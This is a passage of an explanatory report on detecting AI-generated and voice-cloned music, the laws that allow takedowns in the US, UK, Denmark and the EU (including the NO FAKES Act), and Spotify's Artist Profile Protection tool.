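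A detector can fail on songs from a new version of a known generator. Dugelay and colleagues tested SpecTTTra, an existing detector, on songs from the generator Suno, using a measure that combines missed fakes and false alarms. It scored 0.965 out of 1 on version 3.5 but only 0.36 on version 5, which was not in its training data.

Estimates of how much worse detectors do on unfamiliar generators vary a lot. *Echoes* (2026) reports an average equal error rate of 15% for familiar generators and 22% for unfamiliar ones. This is the error rate when a detector is set so that the percentage of fakes it misses equals the percentage of real songs it wrongly flags. Liu and colleagues' results were much better, as their strongest detectors often stayed above 95% accuracy when the researchers left one generator out of the training. One possible reason is that several of the ten generators learned from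 the same licensed music, so leaving one out is an easy test because songs from similar generators remain in the training data.

Editing and compression can also hide the marks. Both are a normal part of releasing music, so neither is evidence that an uploader was trying to avoid detection. Heavy compression reduced the accuracy of Afchar and colleagues' software from 99.8% to between 58% and 74%, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most of Liu and colleagues' strongest detectors handled ordinary compression well. One common kind of edit caused Deezer's published method to miss 94% of AI tracks, although the method still worked after several other kinds.

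Researchers can often repair a weakness once they know about it. Retraining on edited audio reliably restored Afchar and colleagues' high scores. Dugelay and colleagues, who include two of the Deezer researchers, instead redesigned the peak method to withstand changes in playback speed, which are common on TikTok. Speeding up a song by 10% moves a peak at 5,000 hertz by 500 hertz and one at 10,000 hertz by 1,000, so the pattern no longer matches the detector's template. On a logarithmic scale, both peaks move the same distance, so the whole pattern shifts without changing shape. The new detector slides its template along that scale to find the best fit, which also gives an estimate of the speed change.

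On speed-altered Suno songs, the redesigned detector scored 0.986 on the same combined measure, compared with 0.675 for the older method. It has only a few thousand adjustable settings and takes less than five minutes to train. But Dugelay and colleagues trained it on just three generator versions, acknowledge that it doesn't work on others, and haven't tested it on compressed audio. Afchar and colleagues compare this work to maintaining antivirus software, which needs regular updates as new threats appear.

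### Genuine music that sets off the alarm

A false alarm can hurt a musician's income and reputation, so detectors need to recognise human music even when it is unlike their training examples. Liu and colleagues tested this with 8,672 tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, when none of today's generators existed. Deezer's published method correctly recognised 94.4% of them as human. The next best detector recognised 79.8%, wrongly flagging one track in five, and most of the others got fewer than 60% right, even though several of the detectors had been almost perfect on the main test.

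The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the music being tested. In *ArtifactBench*, Oh (2026) ran Deezer's public research code on two sets of real music at the same threshold. It wrongly flagged 2% of one set and 21% of the other. The second set had only about 40 tracks in the final test, so the 21% is imprecise, but the difference is still large. Oh's own detector ranked first, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking, though Oh also published the 17 test tracks on which that detector failed to produce a usable score.

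Neither study tested the system that Deezer runs. Deezer says in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that this system misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. That would make it far better than the research code. This is plausible because Deezer has a large supply of recent uploads to train on and can set a cautious threshold, but the announcement doesn't describe the test behind the numbers. The company also says it has made progress on recognising music from generators it has no examples of, although its own researchers wrote the same month that leading detectors don't generalise in this way.

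An earlier version of Deezer's detector may have missed many AI tracks. Deezer tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the total it had detected was over 42 million by the end of August 2026. The difference is 28.6 million in eight months, or about 118,000 a day, although Deezer was receiving at most about 90,000 a day. It may also have been scanning older parts of its catalogue, or the totals may count slightly different things. But if an improved detector was finding tracks that an earlier version had let through, that version missed far more than two in 1,000.

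### Fake voices, and whose voice it is

A detector for fully AI-generated music may miss a song in which only the voice is artificial, because the human instruments leave less evidence of AI to detect. Liu and colleagues tested a similar case by having a generator remix human recordings. Deezer's published method missed 37% of these remixes, while the best detector caught all of them.

Researchers therefore also build detectors for fake singing. SingFake, a standard test, contains about 29 hours each of real and fake singing by 40 singers in five languages. *Bridging Attribution and Open-Set Detection using Graph-Augmented Instance Learning in Synthetic Speech* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 7.9% on it. On CtrSVDD, another standard test, *Alethia* (2026) reports 10.8% for one version of its model, and a larger version beat a detector trained on the test's own singing data. Both systems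 learned from fake speech, with no singing examples, so the marks of an artificial voice evidently carry over from speech to singing to some extent. However, the CtrSVDD recordings are vocals without instruments, and finished songs are presumably harder.

To find fakes of Beyoncé, software has to recognise her voice, because even a perfect detector of fake singing would only show that a voice is artificial. The software turns each recording into a list of numbers and looks for the known singer with the most similar list. Researchers also turn recordings into lists of numbers to measure how close a voice clone is to the real voice.

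Desblancs, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2024), in *From Real to Cloned Singer Identification*, tested at Deezer whether models could identify the singer behind a cloned voice. They used 377 songs from YouTube with cloned voices of 67 popular singers. Their best model picked the right singer from 800 candidates for only 33% of the clones. On real recordings, it picked the right singer from 700 candidates 81% of the time.

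That model was trained on isolated vocals. Models trained on full songs did much worse on clones, at 13% to 15%, because they had partly learned to recognise each singer's usual backing music, and cloned vocals are often set over someone else's instrumental. Some of the clones were also poor, and voice conversion has improved since 2024, so newer fakes might be easier to match to the right singer.

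In *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal*, Salvi, Koops and Quinton (2025) describe a recogniser they trained at Universal Music on authentic commercial recordings by 2,000 singers. Its equal error rate was 4.3% on other authentic commercial recordings and 19% on a mixture of real and fake songs from social media. In a separate test with many cloning programs, it did worst on clones that didn't sound much like the singer to the researchers.

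The researchers responded by adding a filter that removes obvious fakes before the recogniser identifies the singer. The error rate on the social media songs fell to 16%, partly because the score left out difficult songs. They argue that the best imitations do the most harm, so a system can ignore bad ones. That makes sense for a bad imitation under an unrelated name, which nobody would connect with the artist, but not for one on the artist's own page, though a name search can find it there.

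### What an AI flag says about impersonation

Deezer's April 2026 figures work out to about 170,000 uploads a day, of which 75,000 were fully AI-generated and 95,000 were not. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the 95,000 would mislabel 950 tracks a day. At 0.1% it would mislabel 95, and at the rate Deezer claims, fewer than 10. At the 5.6% that Liu and colleagues measured for Deezer's published method on older music, it would mislabel more than 5,000. If Deezer had been mislabelling that many tracks a day, musicians would surely have complained loudly, so its real false-positive rate is probably much lower.

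If the aim is only to spot AI music, nearly 99% of the flags would be correct even with 950 false alarms, because so many of the uploads really are AI music.

An AI flag is much less useful for spotting impersonation. Sony has recently been making about 620 requests a day. Even if each one concerned a different fully AI-generated song and all of them were on Deezer, they would make up only 0.8% of the 75,000 AI tracks, so more than 99 out of 100 AI flags would be for something other than a fake of a Sony artist. The true share is unknown, because Sony's requests cover many services. Other labels' artists are impersonated too, but even ten times as many fakes would be only about 8% of the flagged tracks.

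Singer recognition provides more useful information, but the songs it has to find are much rarer. Suppose a service checked all 170,000 daily uploads for the voices of Sony's artists, caught all 620 fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of the other uploads. Nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong, with about 1,700 false alarms a day. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, about four fifths of the flags would be right. Salvi and colleagues' 4.3% is well above both rates, and it applies to comparisons with one singer at a time. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more fakes.

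For this reason, several of the researchers warn against automatic removal. Desblancs and colleagues write that singer recognition is often wrong, especially on deepfakes, and shouldn't by itself justify taking a song down. Dugelay and colleagues want a person to make the decision, using the detector's score as one piece of evidence.

### Is it "very simple to fix"?

Oakley has a good case that services could easily recognise fake or AI-generated music at upload. Deezer already scans its uploads and has licensed its detector to outside organisations, including the French collecting society Sacem, so other services wouldn't have to invent one. The published method needs little computing power. Many spammers probably upload songs straight from Suno or Udio, without the edits that confuse detectors. A service that catches most of them makes the business less profitable.

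Streaming services could also stop many fakes without analyzing audio by asking for proof when a new account first claims an artist's profile. Human review of the remaining cases looks manageable. In the singer recognition example, the service would flag about 2,300 songs a day. At one minute per song, five people could listen to all of them in a working day, and a large streaming service could easily afford five reviewers.

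But Oakley's claim is too strong if it covers every kind of fake. A song with a cloned voice over instruments played by people, released under an invented name, would get past a name check and might get past an AI-music detector. Singer recognition is best suited to finding such a song, but the published systems still make too many mistakes to run unsupervised. Detectors also need new training examples as generators change.

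A convincing clone and an approved AI recording can sound exactly alike, so the reviewers would have to ask the artist or the label which one they had.

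## On what legal grounds can an imitation be taken down?

After the artist or label confirms that a song is fake, the label still has to give the streaming service a reason to remove it. Copying an artist's voice doesn't by itself infringe US copyright, which protects works fixed in a lasting form, such as a recording or a written melody. Sony can own a recording of Beyoncé singing, but neither Sony nor Beyoncé has a copyright in how she would sound on a different song.

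Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act also expressly permits soundalikes. The owner of a recording can stop others from copying its actual sounds, but not from making a new recording that consists entirely of other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted sound recording". If a singer studied Harry Styles's phrasing, hired a similar band and recorded a nearly identical version of his single, Sony would have no claim over the recording. The singer would still need a licence for the song, because the melody and lyrics have a separate copyright.

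Congress adopted this rule in the 1970s, when a good imitation took talent and studio time. It probably protects cloned vocals too, since the software produces new sounds instead of replaying old ones. Labels can answer that the software learned from their recordings, but that is mainly a complaint against the company that trained it. Sony is pursuing that complaint in its lawsuits against Suno and Udio. The same complaint doesn't give Sony an obvious claim against everyone who uploads a song made with those tools. In July 2024 the US Copyright Office concluded that existing law didn't protect people enough against such imitations and recommended a new federal law.

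### What a label can still claim

Many fakes are open to challenge on some other ground.

| Ground | What the label or artist has to show | A fake that would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in a recording | The fake contains part of a real recording, such as a sample or the original backing track | A song made entirely of new sounds |
| Copyright in a song | The fake uses a protected melody or lyrics without a licence | A new song in the artist's style |
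| Copyright in artwork | The cover copies a protected photo or design | A cover with a new image |
| Trademark or false association | The artist's name, or something similar, is likely to mislead people about who made or approved the song | A song that gives no hint of the artist |
| Right of publicity | Someone used the artist's identity commercially, in a place where the law protects it | A song that nobody would connect with the artist |
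| The service's own rules | The song breaks the terms for uploads | Depends on the service |

The claim over the song is weaker than it looks, partly because record labels usually own recordings while music publishers control the songs. A label may therefore have to ask a publisher to complain. In the US, audio streaming services also hold a blanket licence for the songs in their catalogues. If an impostor uploads a clone of Freddie Mercury's voice singing someone else's hit, that licence may cover the melody and lyrics.

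Copyright can do little against a fake like "Riding High", the single that Maiberg put on Lathe of Heaven's pages. The song, recording and cover were all new, so the band could not have identified a copied work in a copyright notice. It could have complained, under trademark law or the services' rules, that someone had used its name to mislead listeners.

The right of publicity comes closest to protecting a voice. It lets a person control the commercial use of their name, likeness and, in some places, voice. In the US it comes from state law, and some states don't protect voices or people who have died.

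### How a copyright takedown works

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 sets the procedure for copyright complaints in the US. Under the act, a copyright owner can't collect damages from a website that stores its users' infringing uploads if the site meets several conditions, including removing the uploads when the owner complains.

The owner sends a written notice to the agent that the site has registered to receive them. The notice must identify the copyrighted work and the infringing upload, with enough detail for the site to find the upload. It must also include contact details, a signature, and a statement that the sender believes in good faith that nobody authorised the use. The sender must swear, under penalty of perjury, that they have authority to act for the owner. This oath doesn't cover the claim of infringement, so a sender who is wrong about that hasn't committed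 perjury.

The site then has to remove the material "expeditiously", which the law doesn't define in hours or days. It also needs a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. A site can refuse a notice that looks wrong, but it then gives up its protection for that upload. It isn't automatically liable, since the owner would still have to prove infringement in court. Most sites comply with notices because doing so carries almost no risk.

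An uploader who objects can send a counter-notice. It must give the uploader's name and address, identify the removed material, state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and accept the authority of a US federal court. The site forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues first. Having to give a name and address presumably deters many impostors, and may deter some honest uploaders too.

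Someone who knowingly makes a false claim in a takedown notice has to pay for the harm it causes, including legal fees. But it is hard to prove that the sender knew the claim was false. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a mother sued after Universal had YouTube take down a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court held in 2015 that a copyright owner must consider whether a use is lawful before sending a notice, but that an honest belief that the use is unlawful is enough, even if it is unreasonable.

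This procedure suits YouTube better than Spotify. The DMCA's rules for stored material were written for user uploads, but Spotify receives most of its music from distributors under contract. Those contracts normally let Spotify remove a song even without a valid copyright notice. The uploader may then have to appeal to the distributor, whose support may be slow, as some DistroKid artists complained in October.

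### Copyright notices and impersonation complaints

An impersonation complaint concerns the artist's identity. The complainant tells the service who the artist is, how the song imitates or falsely names them, and that the artist didn't approve it. The complainant doesn't have to identify a copied work. For example, a voice clone can break Spotify's rule on vocal impersonation even if every sound in it is new.

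The DMCA doesn't apply to these complaints, so the service decides what evidence it requires, how fast it acts and whether the uploader can appeal. Artists get wider protection than copyright gives them, but only while the service chooses to offer it. If the service removes a song by mistake, the uploader has no statutory right to file a counter-notice.

US copyright law doesn't support a takedown notice whose only complaint is that a voice sounds familiar. A label may still be tempted to send one, because the DMCA gives services a strong reason to act on copyright notices. Sony's totals don't show how many of its requests relied on copyright.

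### Why services removed "Heart on My Sleeve"

Universal found a conventional ground for removing "Heart on My Sleeve" in April 2023. The song opened with Metro Boomin's producer tag, a short spoken clip that identifies a hip-hop producer's work. The Verge reported at the time that Universal's copyright notice to YouTube cited the tag as an unlicensed sample.

Apart from the sampled tag and the two cloned voices, the song was original. Without the tag, Universal would have had to argue that the imitation itself, or the training behind it, infringed copyright. The removal was therefore a poor test of whether copyright covers a cloned voice, and an impostor could avoid the same claim by leaving the tag out.

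Spotify, Apple Music and other services also dropped the song, but didn't publicly explain which rule they had applied. They had good commercial reasons to cooperate with Universal because they need its catalogue. A label with less bargaining power might have had to argue its case.

### Why services removed "I Run"

The 2025 hit "I Run" is by the British dance act Haven, the duo of producers Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue. Walker sang the vocal and used AI to make it sound female. The tools came from Suno, according to Synnistry's *The Mess Behind HAVEN's I Run*. Haven said it used prompts for "soulful vocal samples", according to the law firm CMS's *AI, voice cloning, and the future of music royalties* (2026).

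Many listeners thought they were hearing the British singer Jorja Smith. Smith said on TikTok that she wasn't on the song. According to Beck in *The music industry is getting used to AI*, Haven had briefly encouraged the comparison by hashtagging her name in a post that it later deleted. Haven denied using her voice as a reference. The major streaming services removed the song on 14 November 2025, after it reached number 11 on Spotify in the US.

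#### Who sent the notices

Complex reported that Billboard cited "dozens" of takedown notices as its reason for withholding the song from its chart. Synnistry names the senders as The Orchard, Sony's distribution company, the IFPI, and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the US labels' trade group, but the better-established outlets don't confirm this.

Synnistry's account warrants some caution because it also describes Smith as signed to The Orchard. CMS likewise calls The Orchard her label and says it was reportedly claiming royalties. But Smith's label is FAMM, an independent company she owns, according to The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025), and FAMM publicly demanded a share of the money. The Orchard could well have sent notices on FAMM's behalf, since distributors often do this for the labels they serve. But its involvement is unconfirmed, and "I Run" is not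 a proven example of the requests in Sony's count.

#### What the notices claimed

Reports also differ about the legal ground. Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith's label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track* described notices that alleged artist impersonation. Townsend's (2025) *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* reported that the notices claimed a breach of copyright for "impersonating" Smith. According to Beck, Spotify told The Washington Post that the song had violated its impersonation policy.

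These accounts are compatible, since the complainants may have sent copyright notices and Spotify may have reviewed the song under its own rule instead. If the notices treated a similar voice as copyright infringement, their legal basis was weak in the US. Spotify's explanation is more useful because Spotify made the decision and its rule covers voices.

The Music reported that people re-uploaded the song many times and that the credits later listed another singer, Kaitlin Aragon. The song had entered the Australian top ten at number 8 in mid-November. According to Townsend's figures, it had 1.95 billion views across about 503,000 TikTok videos by 1 December.

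FAMM still objected after Aragon's vocal replaced the AI one. It said both versions infringed Smith's rights and took unfair advantage of the songwriters she had worked with, according to MusicRadar. It also accused Haven of appearing "to revel in the confusion". That is a reasonable complaint about the first version's publicity, which may have helped the second become popular. But a rule against vocal imitation wouldn't normally cover a recording by another human singer. To challenge the second version under copyright, FAMM would need to show that it copied a particular song, or persuade a court that using AI trained on Smith's catalogue made the result unlawful.

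### From *Midler v. Ford* to the ELVIS Act

US courts began protecting singers' voices well before AI could clone them. In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial, but her agent refused. The agency hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The agency had a licence for the song, so Midler could not rely on copyright.

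In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court held that Bette Midler could sue under California law over an imitation of her voice. A jury later awarded her $400,000. The rule applies when someone deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Each of these conditions could be hard to meet in a case about streaming. Beyoncé's voice would easily qualify as distinctive and widely known, but Emily Portman's might not. A court would also have to decide whether selling the song itself is enough, since an impostor's song doesn't advertise another product.

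Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, adds voices to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses, and covers simulated voices as well as real ones. It applies to anyone who knowingly makes a person's voice available to the public without authorisation, not only to advertisers. It also applies to people who supply software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised imitations. A label such as Sony can sue on behalf of an artist it has under exclusive contract.

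But it is still a state law, and it may not work against the companies that host the fakes. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields websites from most claims over what their users post, with an exception for intellectual property law. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes state laws such as the right of publicity. The court that covers California and the rest of the western US has held that it does not. An artist with a good claim against an anonymous impostor may therefore have no claim against the website. This is probably one of the loopholes Kooker had in mind when he complained to senators in 2023.

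### The United Kingdom

British law gives people no general right to control their voice or image. Performers have rights in their performances, but these cover recording and copying a performance, not imitating it.

The closest substitute is passing off, a claim against someone who misleads the public about where a product comes from. The artist must show that the public knows and values their work, that the defendant misrepresented something as the artist's, and that this caused damage. In 2015 Rihanna won a passing off case over T-shirts carrying her photo, because customers might have thought she had approved them. The judges also said that she had no right in her image as such.

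An AI song on Harry Styles's profile fits passing off quite well, since listeners will assume from his name that he made it. A voice clone released under an invented name fits badly unless something else suggests the artist is involved. In the "I Run" dispute, the hashtag could have mattered more legally than the resemblance.

On 18 March 2026, the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* addressed both AI training and imitation. Ministers had dropped the planned exception for training and told Parliament that the government "no longer has a preferred option". The law firm Hogan Lovells explained that this leaves the existing copyright rules in place for now. This was a victory for the labels, but it doesn't settle how those rules apply to models trained abroad.

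The government promised only a consultation on digital replicas, the legal term for computer-made likenesses of a real person's voice or appearance. The consultation, planned for summer 2026, would cover how to deal with the harm replicas cause while protecting legitimate uses. The government was also considering a new right over replicas or personality, according to Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking*. A House of Lords committee had called for protection against unauthorised replicas on 6 March, LexBlog reported. The March decisions therefore gave Sony what it wanted on training but no new way to remove a cloned voice.

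### Denmark and the European Union

Denmark has proposed one of the most direct solutions, a bill that would amend its Copyright Act to stop people from sharing realistic digital imitations without consent. Mondaq reports that one part covers artists' performances and another covers the personal characteristics of ordinary people. According to Irish Legal News' *Denmark responds to deepfake era with copyright protection for faces and voices*, the plan has exceptions for parody and satire and had been agreed by the governing coalition and six opposition parties, which together held more than 80% of the seats in parliament.

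The Danish proposal was still a draft on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (*Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes*, 2026). The Commission had commented on the draft on 3 February. Some early headlines implied that it was already law.

Another limit is that large platforms would have to block illegal imitations only for users in Denmark, so the same song could stay available elsewhere, as the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), pointed out. A fake Styles song blocked in Denmark could keep earning royalties in Sweden. EPRS suggested that the proposal might show a need for an EU-wide category of illegal content. A streaming service might still remove a song everywhere, because that is simpler than blocking it in one small country.

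The EU's AI Act instead requires disclosure. Under Article 50, companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a way that software can detect, and people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. For artistic or satirical work, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment is enough. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, although the Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market longer to add the marks.

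These duties don't give artists a right to have anything removed, and an impostor is unlikely to add a label voluntarily. The marks inside the files could still help if they survive editing, because a service could check for them at upload.

### What the NO FAKES Act would create

Marsha Blackburn, Chris Coons and other members of the US Congress introduced the current NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026 (Blackburn's Senate office, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The details below come from a replacement text that Coons and Blackburn then offered for the US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

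The bill would give everyone a federal property right in digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The right would cover only replicas that are new, computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular person. People couldn't sell the right outright while alive, and a licence could last at most ten years unless a union agreement covered it. After death, the right would pass to their heirs for ten years. The heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they kept using the voice or likeness publicly.

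Keeping the artist's recordings on sale would count as public use, so Mercury's heirs could probably register a right lasting until 2061, and Blaze Foley's until 2059.

Labels could enforce the right without owning it. A company with an exclusive recording contract, or an exclusive licence to distribute an artist's recordings, could send notices and sue. Sony would no longer need to search a fake for a sample, as Universal apparently did with "Heart on My Sleeve".

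Two provisions would make the right much stricter than many impersonation rules. A disclaimer is no defence, so a fan who honestly labelled a cloned Mercury vocal could still be liable. Accidental resemblance is a defence only if the real person isn't publicly known or their voice has no commercial value. If Haven's vocal was identifiable as Smith's, showing that nobody intended the likeness might not help. A human singer who naturally sounds like Smith would not be liable, because that voice isn't computer-generated.

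The bill protects voices and likenesses, but not names. The songs on Lathe of Heaven's and Foley's pages didn't imitate the artists' voices, so they wouldn't be digital replicas. If much of Sony's count consists of poor imitations under famous names, the bill would cover fewer of those songs than its supporters' arguments imply. Removing the rest would still depend on trademark law and the services' rules.

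#### What platforms would have to do

A service's duties would depend on how it gets its material. A site that mainly hosts users' uploads, such as YouTube, would have to register an agent and remove a replica as soon as technically and practically feasible after a valid notice. It would also have to remove later uploads that matched the file's digital fingerprint, which would address Sony's complaint that removed songs reappear. But the fingerprint must be almost certain to match only that file, so a slightly altered copy could escape removal.

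Music that reaches Spotify through distributors seems to fall under the bill's rule for material other than user uploads. Under that rule, a music service is liable only if it knows that a replica is unauthorised or deliberately avoids finding out, and it can escape liability by acting promptly once it knows. It wouldn't have to keep matching copies down. The bill also expressly mentions companies that supply recordings to music services, as DistroKid does. A distributor that kept delivering a cloned Styles vocal after learning it was unauthorised could therefore be liable itself.

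An individual would owe at least $5,000 for each infringing work. A company would generally owe at least $25,000, and a platform that hadn't made a good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000. Artists could instead claim their actual losses and the infringer's profits if the total was higher.

The latest version also lets uploaders object. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* calls this the most significant change and notes that earlier versions were criticized for lacking it. The law firm compares the procedure to the DMCA's, but the new procedure is harder on the uploader. The counter-notice needs a handwritten signature witnessed in person by a notary. The platform must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the material, and it may choose not to restore it.

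Knowingly false notices would cost senders more than they do now, at least $25,000 each. Failing to consider in good faith whether an exception applied would count as a knowing falsehood. If one in a hundred of Sony's 260,000 requests were wrong, and Sony had sent those 2,600 as separate notices without considering exceptions in good faith, it would owe at least $65 million. Honest mistakes wouldn't trigger the penalty, but the risk should discourage labels from sending notices automatically without anyone checking them.

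### The case for the bill and the objections

Labels and performers argue that a person's voice needs the same protection nationwide and a quick way to enforce it. The RIAA's statement on the new bill (2026) pointed to support from unions, AI developers, child safety groups and some free speech advocates. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA collected 16,000 signatures for an open letter in favour (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). Such broad support is politically useful, but it doesn't show that the bill is well designed. The legal argument is stronger, because a singer's protection currently varies by state and is weakest against the websites that could remove a deepfake song.

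Shortly before the Senate Judiciary Committee voted, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas (Trendacosta, 2026, *Tell Congress*). Senator Ted Cruz later asked whether the bill could cover satire from sites like The Onion, or the AI images that President Trump shares.

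The bill exempts genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as news reports and many biographical works. It also protects nonprofit libraries and educational institutions. A comedian who used Styles's voice to mock him would have a good argument for exemption, while an impostor selling a fake single wouldn't. But parody is exempt only if it is "consistent with the public interest", which leaves room for dispute.

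The more serious problem is that the platform makes the first decision. When it receives a notice about a parody, it must either remove the song or risk at least $25,000 in damages. The bill lowers the damages if the platform reasonably believed that the material wasn't a digital replica. But a parody may be an obvious replica and still be lawful, so this protection might not apply when a platform wrongly concludes that an exclusion covers the song. Removing it is therefore the safer choice. A satirical song about this week's news could then lose its audience during the 14-day wait, even if the comedian found a notary the same day.

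Supporters have argued that the bill would protect innovation rather than stifle it, a claim made in the title of C4IP's *Fact Check* (2026). C4IP campaigns for intellectual property rights, and it published this reply in February, before the current counter-notice procedure existed. The bill's text partly supports its position on technology. The ban on tools covers those designed or marketed to copy specific people, so a general music generator wouldn't be illegal just because someone could use it to imitate Beyoncé. This protects developers better than it protects comedians, but Congress could reduce the danger to parody by dropping the notary requirement and making platforms restore a song when nobody sues.

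### Where the bill stands

The US Senate Judiciary Committee approved the No Fakes Act on 18 June 2026 (Manfredi, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, 2026; Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). It sent an amended version to the full Senate on 24 June.

On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. He said the free speech questions needed more work and offered to help with them. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" and pointed to its hearings and broad bipartisan support.

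The objection blocked the shortcut, but the bill could still pass in an ordinary vote. Both chambers would have to approve it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise its sponsors will have to introduce a new version, their fifth since 2023.

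## What do streaming services do to stop or label the fakes?

While the NO FAKES Act is stalled in the Senate, what happens to a cloned voice depends largely on the streaming services' own rules. Spotify has introduced several measures since September 2025. Some remove fakes or keep them off artists' pages, while others only tell listeners how a song was made or whether the performer is a real person.

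### Spotify's rules of September 2025

The impersonation policy that Spotify announced that month allows a song to imitate an artist's voice only with the artist's permission. Leaving the artist's name out of the metadata doesn't exempt a song, as the removal of "I Run" showed. But Spotify presented the policy as a clearer way to handle claims about voice clones, so it seems to depend on someone recognising the voice and complaining.

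The policy on voices doesn't help much with a fake that sounds nothing like the artist. If the fake is on the artist's own page, Spotify can treat it as a content mismatch. In 2025, Spotify promised to put more resources into mismatch reports, shorten the wait for a review and let artists report a song before its release. Early reporting only helps artists who know a song is coming, and at the time most had no easy way to find out. Spotify hasn't published waiting times since then, so it's hard to tell whether The Sweet Enoughs would still wait six weeks.

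Spotify also announced a filter that tags spam and its uploaders so that Spotify can stop recommending their music. On 20 October 2026, Spotify reported that it had removed more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from its recommendations. This kept them out of personalised playlists such as Discover Weekly and Release Radar (Houghton, 2026, *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*).

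However, Holt (2026) pointed out in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* that Spotify hadn't necessarily deleted those tracks. Losing recommendations hurts an unknown piano track more than a deepfake, because a fan who searches for "Harry Styles" can find a song under his name without a recommendation.

*Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) gives the same figure of 75 million deleted tracks that Spotify reported in September 2025. If this is the same count, as seems likely, it can't show whether removals rose or fell in the following year.

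### Artist Profile Protection

Spotify's Artist Profile Protection lets artists check the songs that distributors deliver under their names. The company began testing it in March 2026, about a week after Kooker's speech in London. It left beta and opened to all artists on 17 November, as Houghton reported in *Spotify Opens Artist Profile Protection to All Artists* (2026).

An artist or a member of their team has to turn the feature on in Spotify for Artists, the site where musicians manage their profiles. Spotify then notifies them of new releases that list the artist as main performer, featured guest or remixer. What happens next depends on which of two settings they chose, according to Spotify's help page.

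| What the artist does | Review setting (the default) | Block setting |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the release | No approval needed | The song appears on the artist's profile |
| Rejects the release | The song leaves the profile, or never reaches it | The song never reaches the profile |
| Nothing | The song goes live on schedule under the artist's name | The song doesn't list the artist and may miss its release date |

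Under either setting, artists can act before the release or up to 28 days after it. A rejected song also doesn't affect the artist's statistics or Spotify's recommendations to the artist's listeners.

In the first version, Spotify kept a song off the profile if the artist didn't respond, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Amid rise of AI deepfakes, Spotify to let artists vet releases*. This protected inattentive artists from impostors, but a musician who forgot to respond could delay their own single. By September Spotify had changed the default so that a song appears if the artist doesn't respond, and it was testing the stricter setting with a small group. That setting is meant for profiles that often receive incorrect or impersonating releases.

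The new default gives much less protection to inactive bands such as Here We Go Magic, because a fake goes live if nobody reads the notification.

The Block setting would suit dead or inactive artists better. In March Spotify recommended the tool to people who manage their catalogue very actively, but artists who rarely release music would have little to approve. Blaze Foley's label, for example, could block everything and would rarely have to do anything else. The label would still have to know about the setting and turn it on, and some of these artists have nobody managing their profiles.

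Artists who use Block also get an artist key, a code that trusted distributors can attach to a release so that it skips manual approval. An impostor with the key could presumably get a fake through the same way, so Spotify tells artists never to post the key publicly and will replace it if it leaks.

#### Why a rejected song can still appear

Rejecting a song removes the artist's name from it, but doesn't necessarily remove the recording from Spotify. Suppose an impostor clones Beyoncé's voice and uploads a song by an invented DJ "featuring Beyoncé". If her team rejects the credit, the song can still go live under the DJ's name. EmuBands' *Spotify Artist Profile Protection*, a distributor's guide to the tool, explains that a release can go ahead without a featured artist who declines.

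The block is stronger when the fake names Beyoncé as the main artist, because the song can't go live for any listed artist until she approves it. But the impostor could try again with a slightly different name. Her team would have to report the recording separately to get it taken down.

A rejection on Spotify also has no effect on other services. If Lathe of Heaven had been able to use Block in September, the band could probably have kept "Riding High" off its Spotify page, but not off its pages elsewhere.

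Some deliveries also bypass the tool. In March Spotify said the tool covered releases from "most providers", according to Music Week's *Amid concerns about AI fakes, Spotify trials Artist Profile Protection feature*. EmuBands' guide still warns that artists may be unable to reject releases from some providers, so an impostor could avoid the tool by using one of them. Spotify also lets some redelivered songs through without a review if they resemble tracks already live on the profile. An impostor couldn't easily use this route for a new song, but might for a close copy of an old one.

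### AI Credits, verification and AI Persona badges

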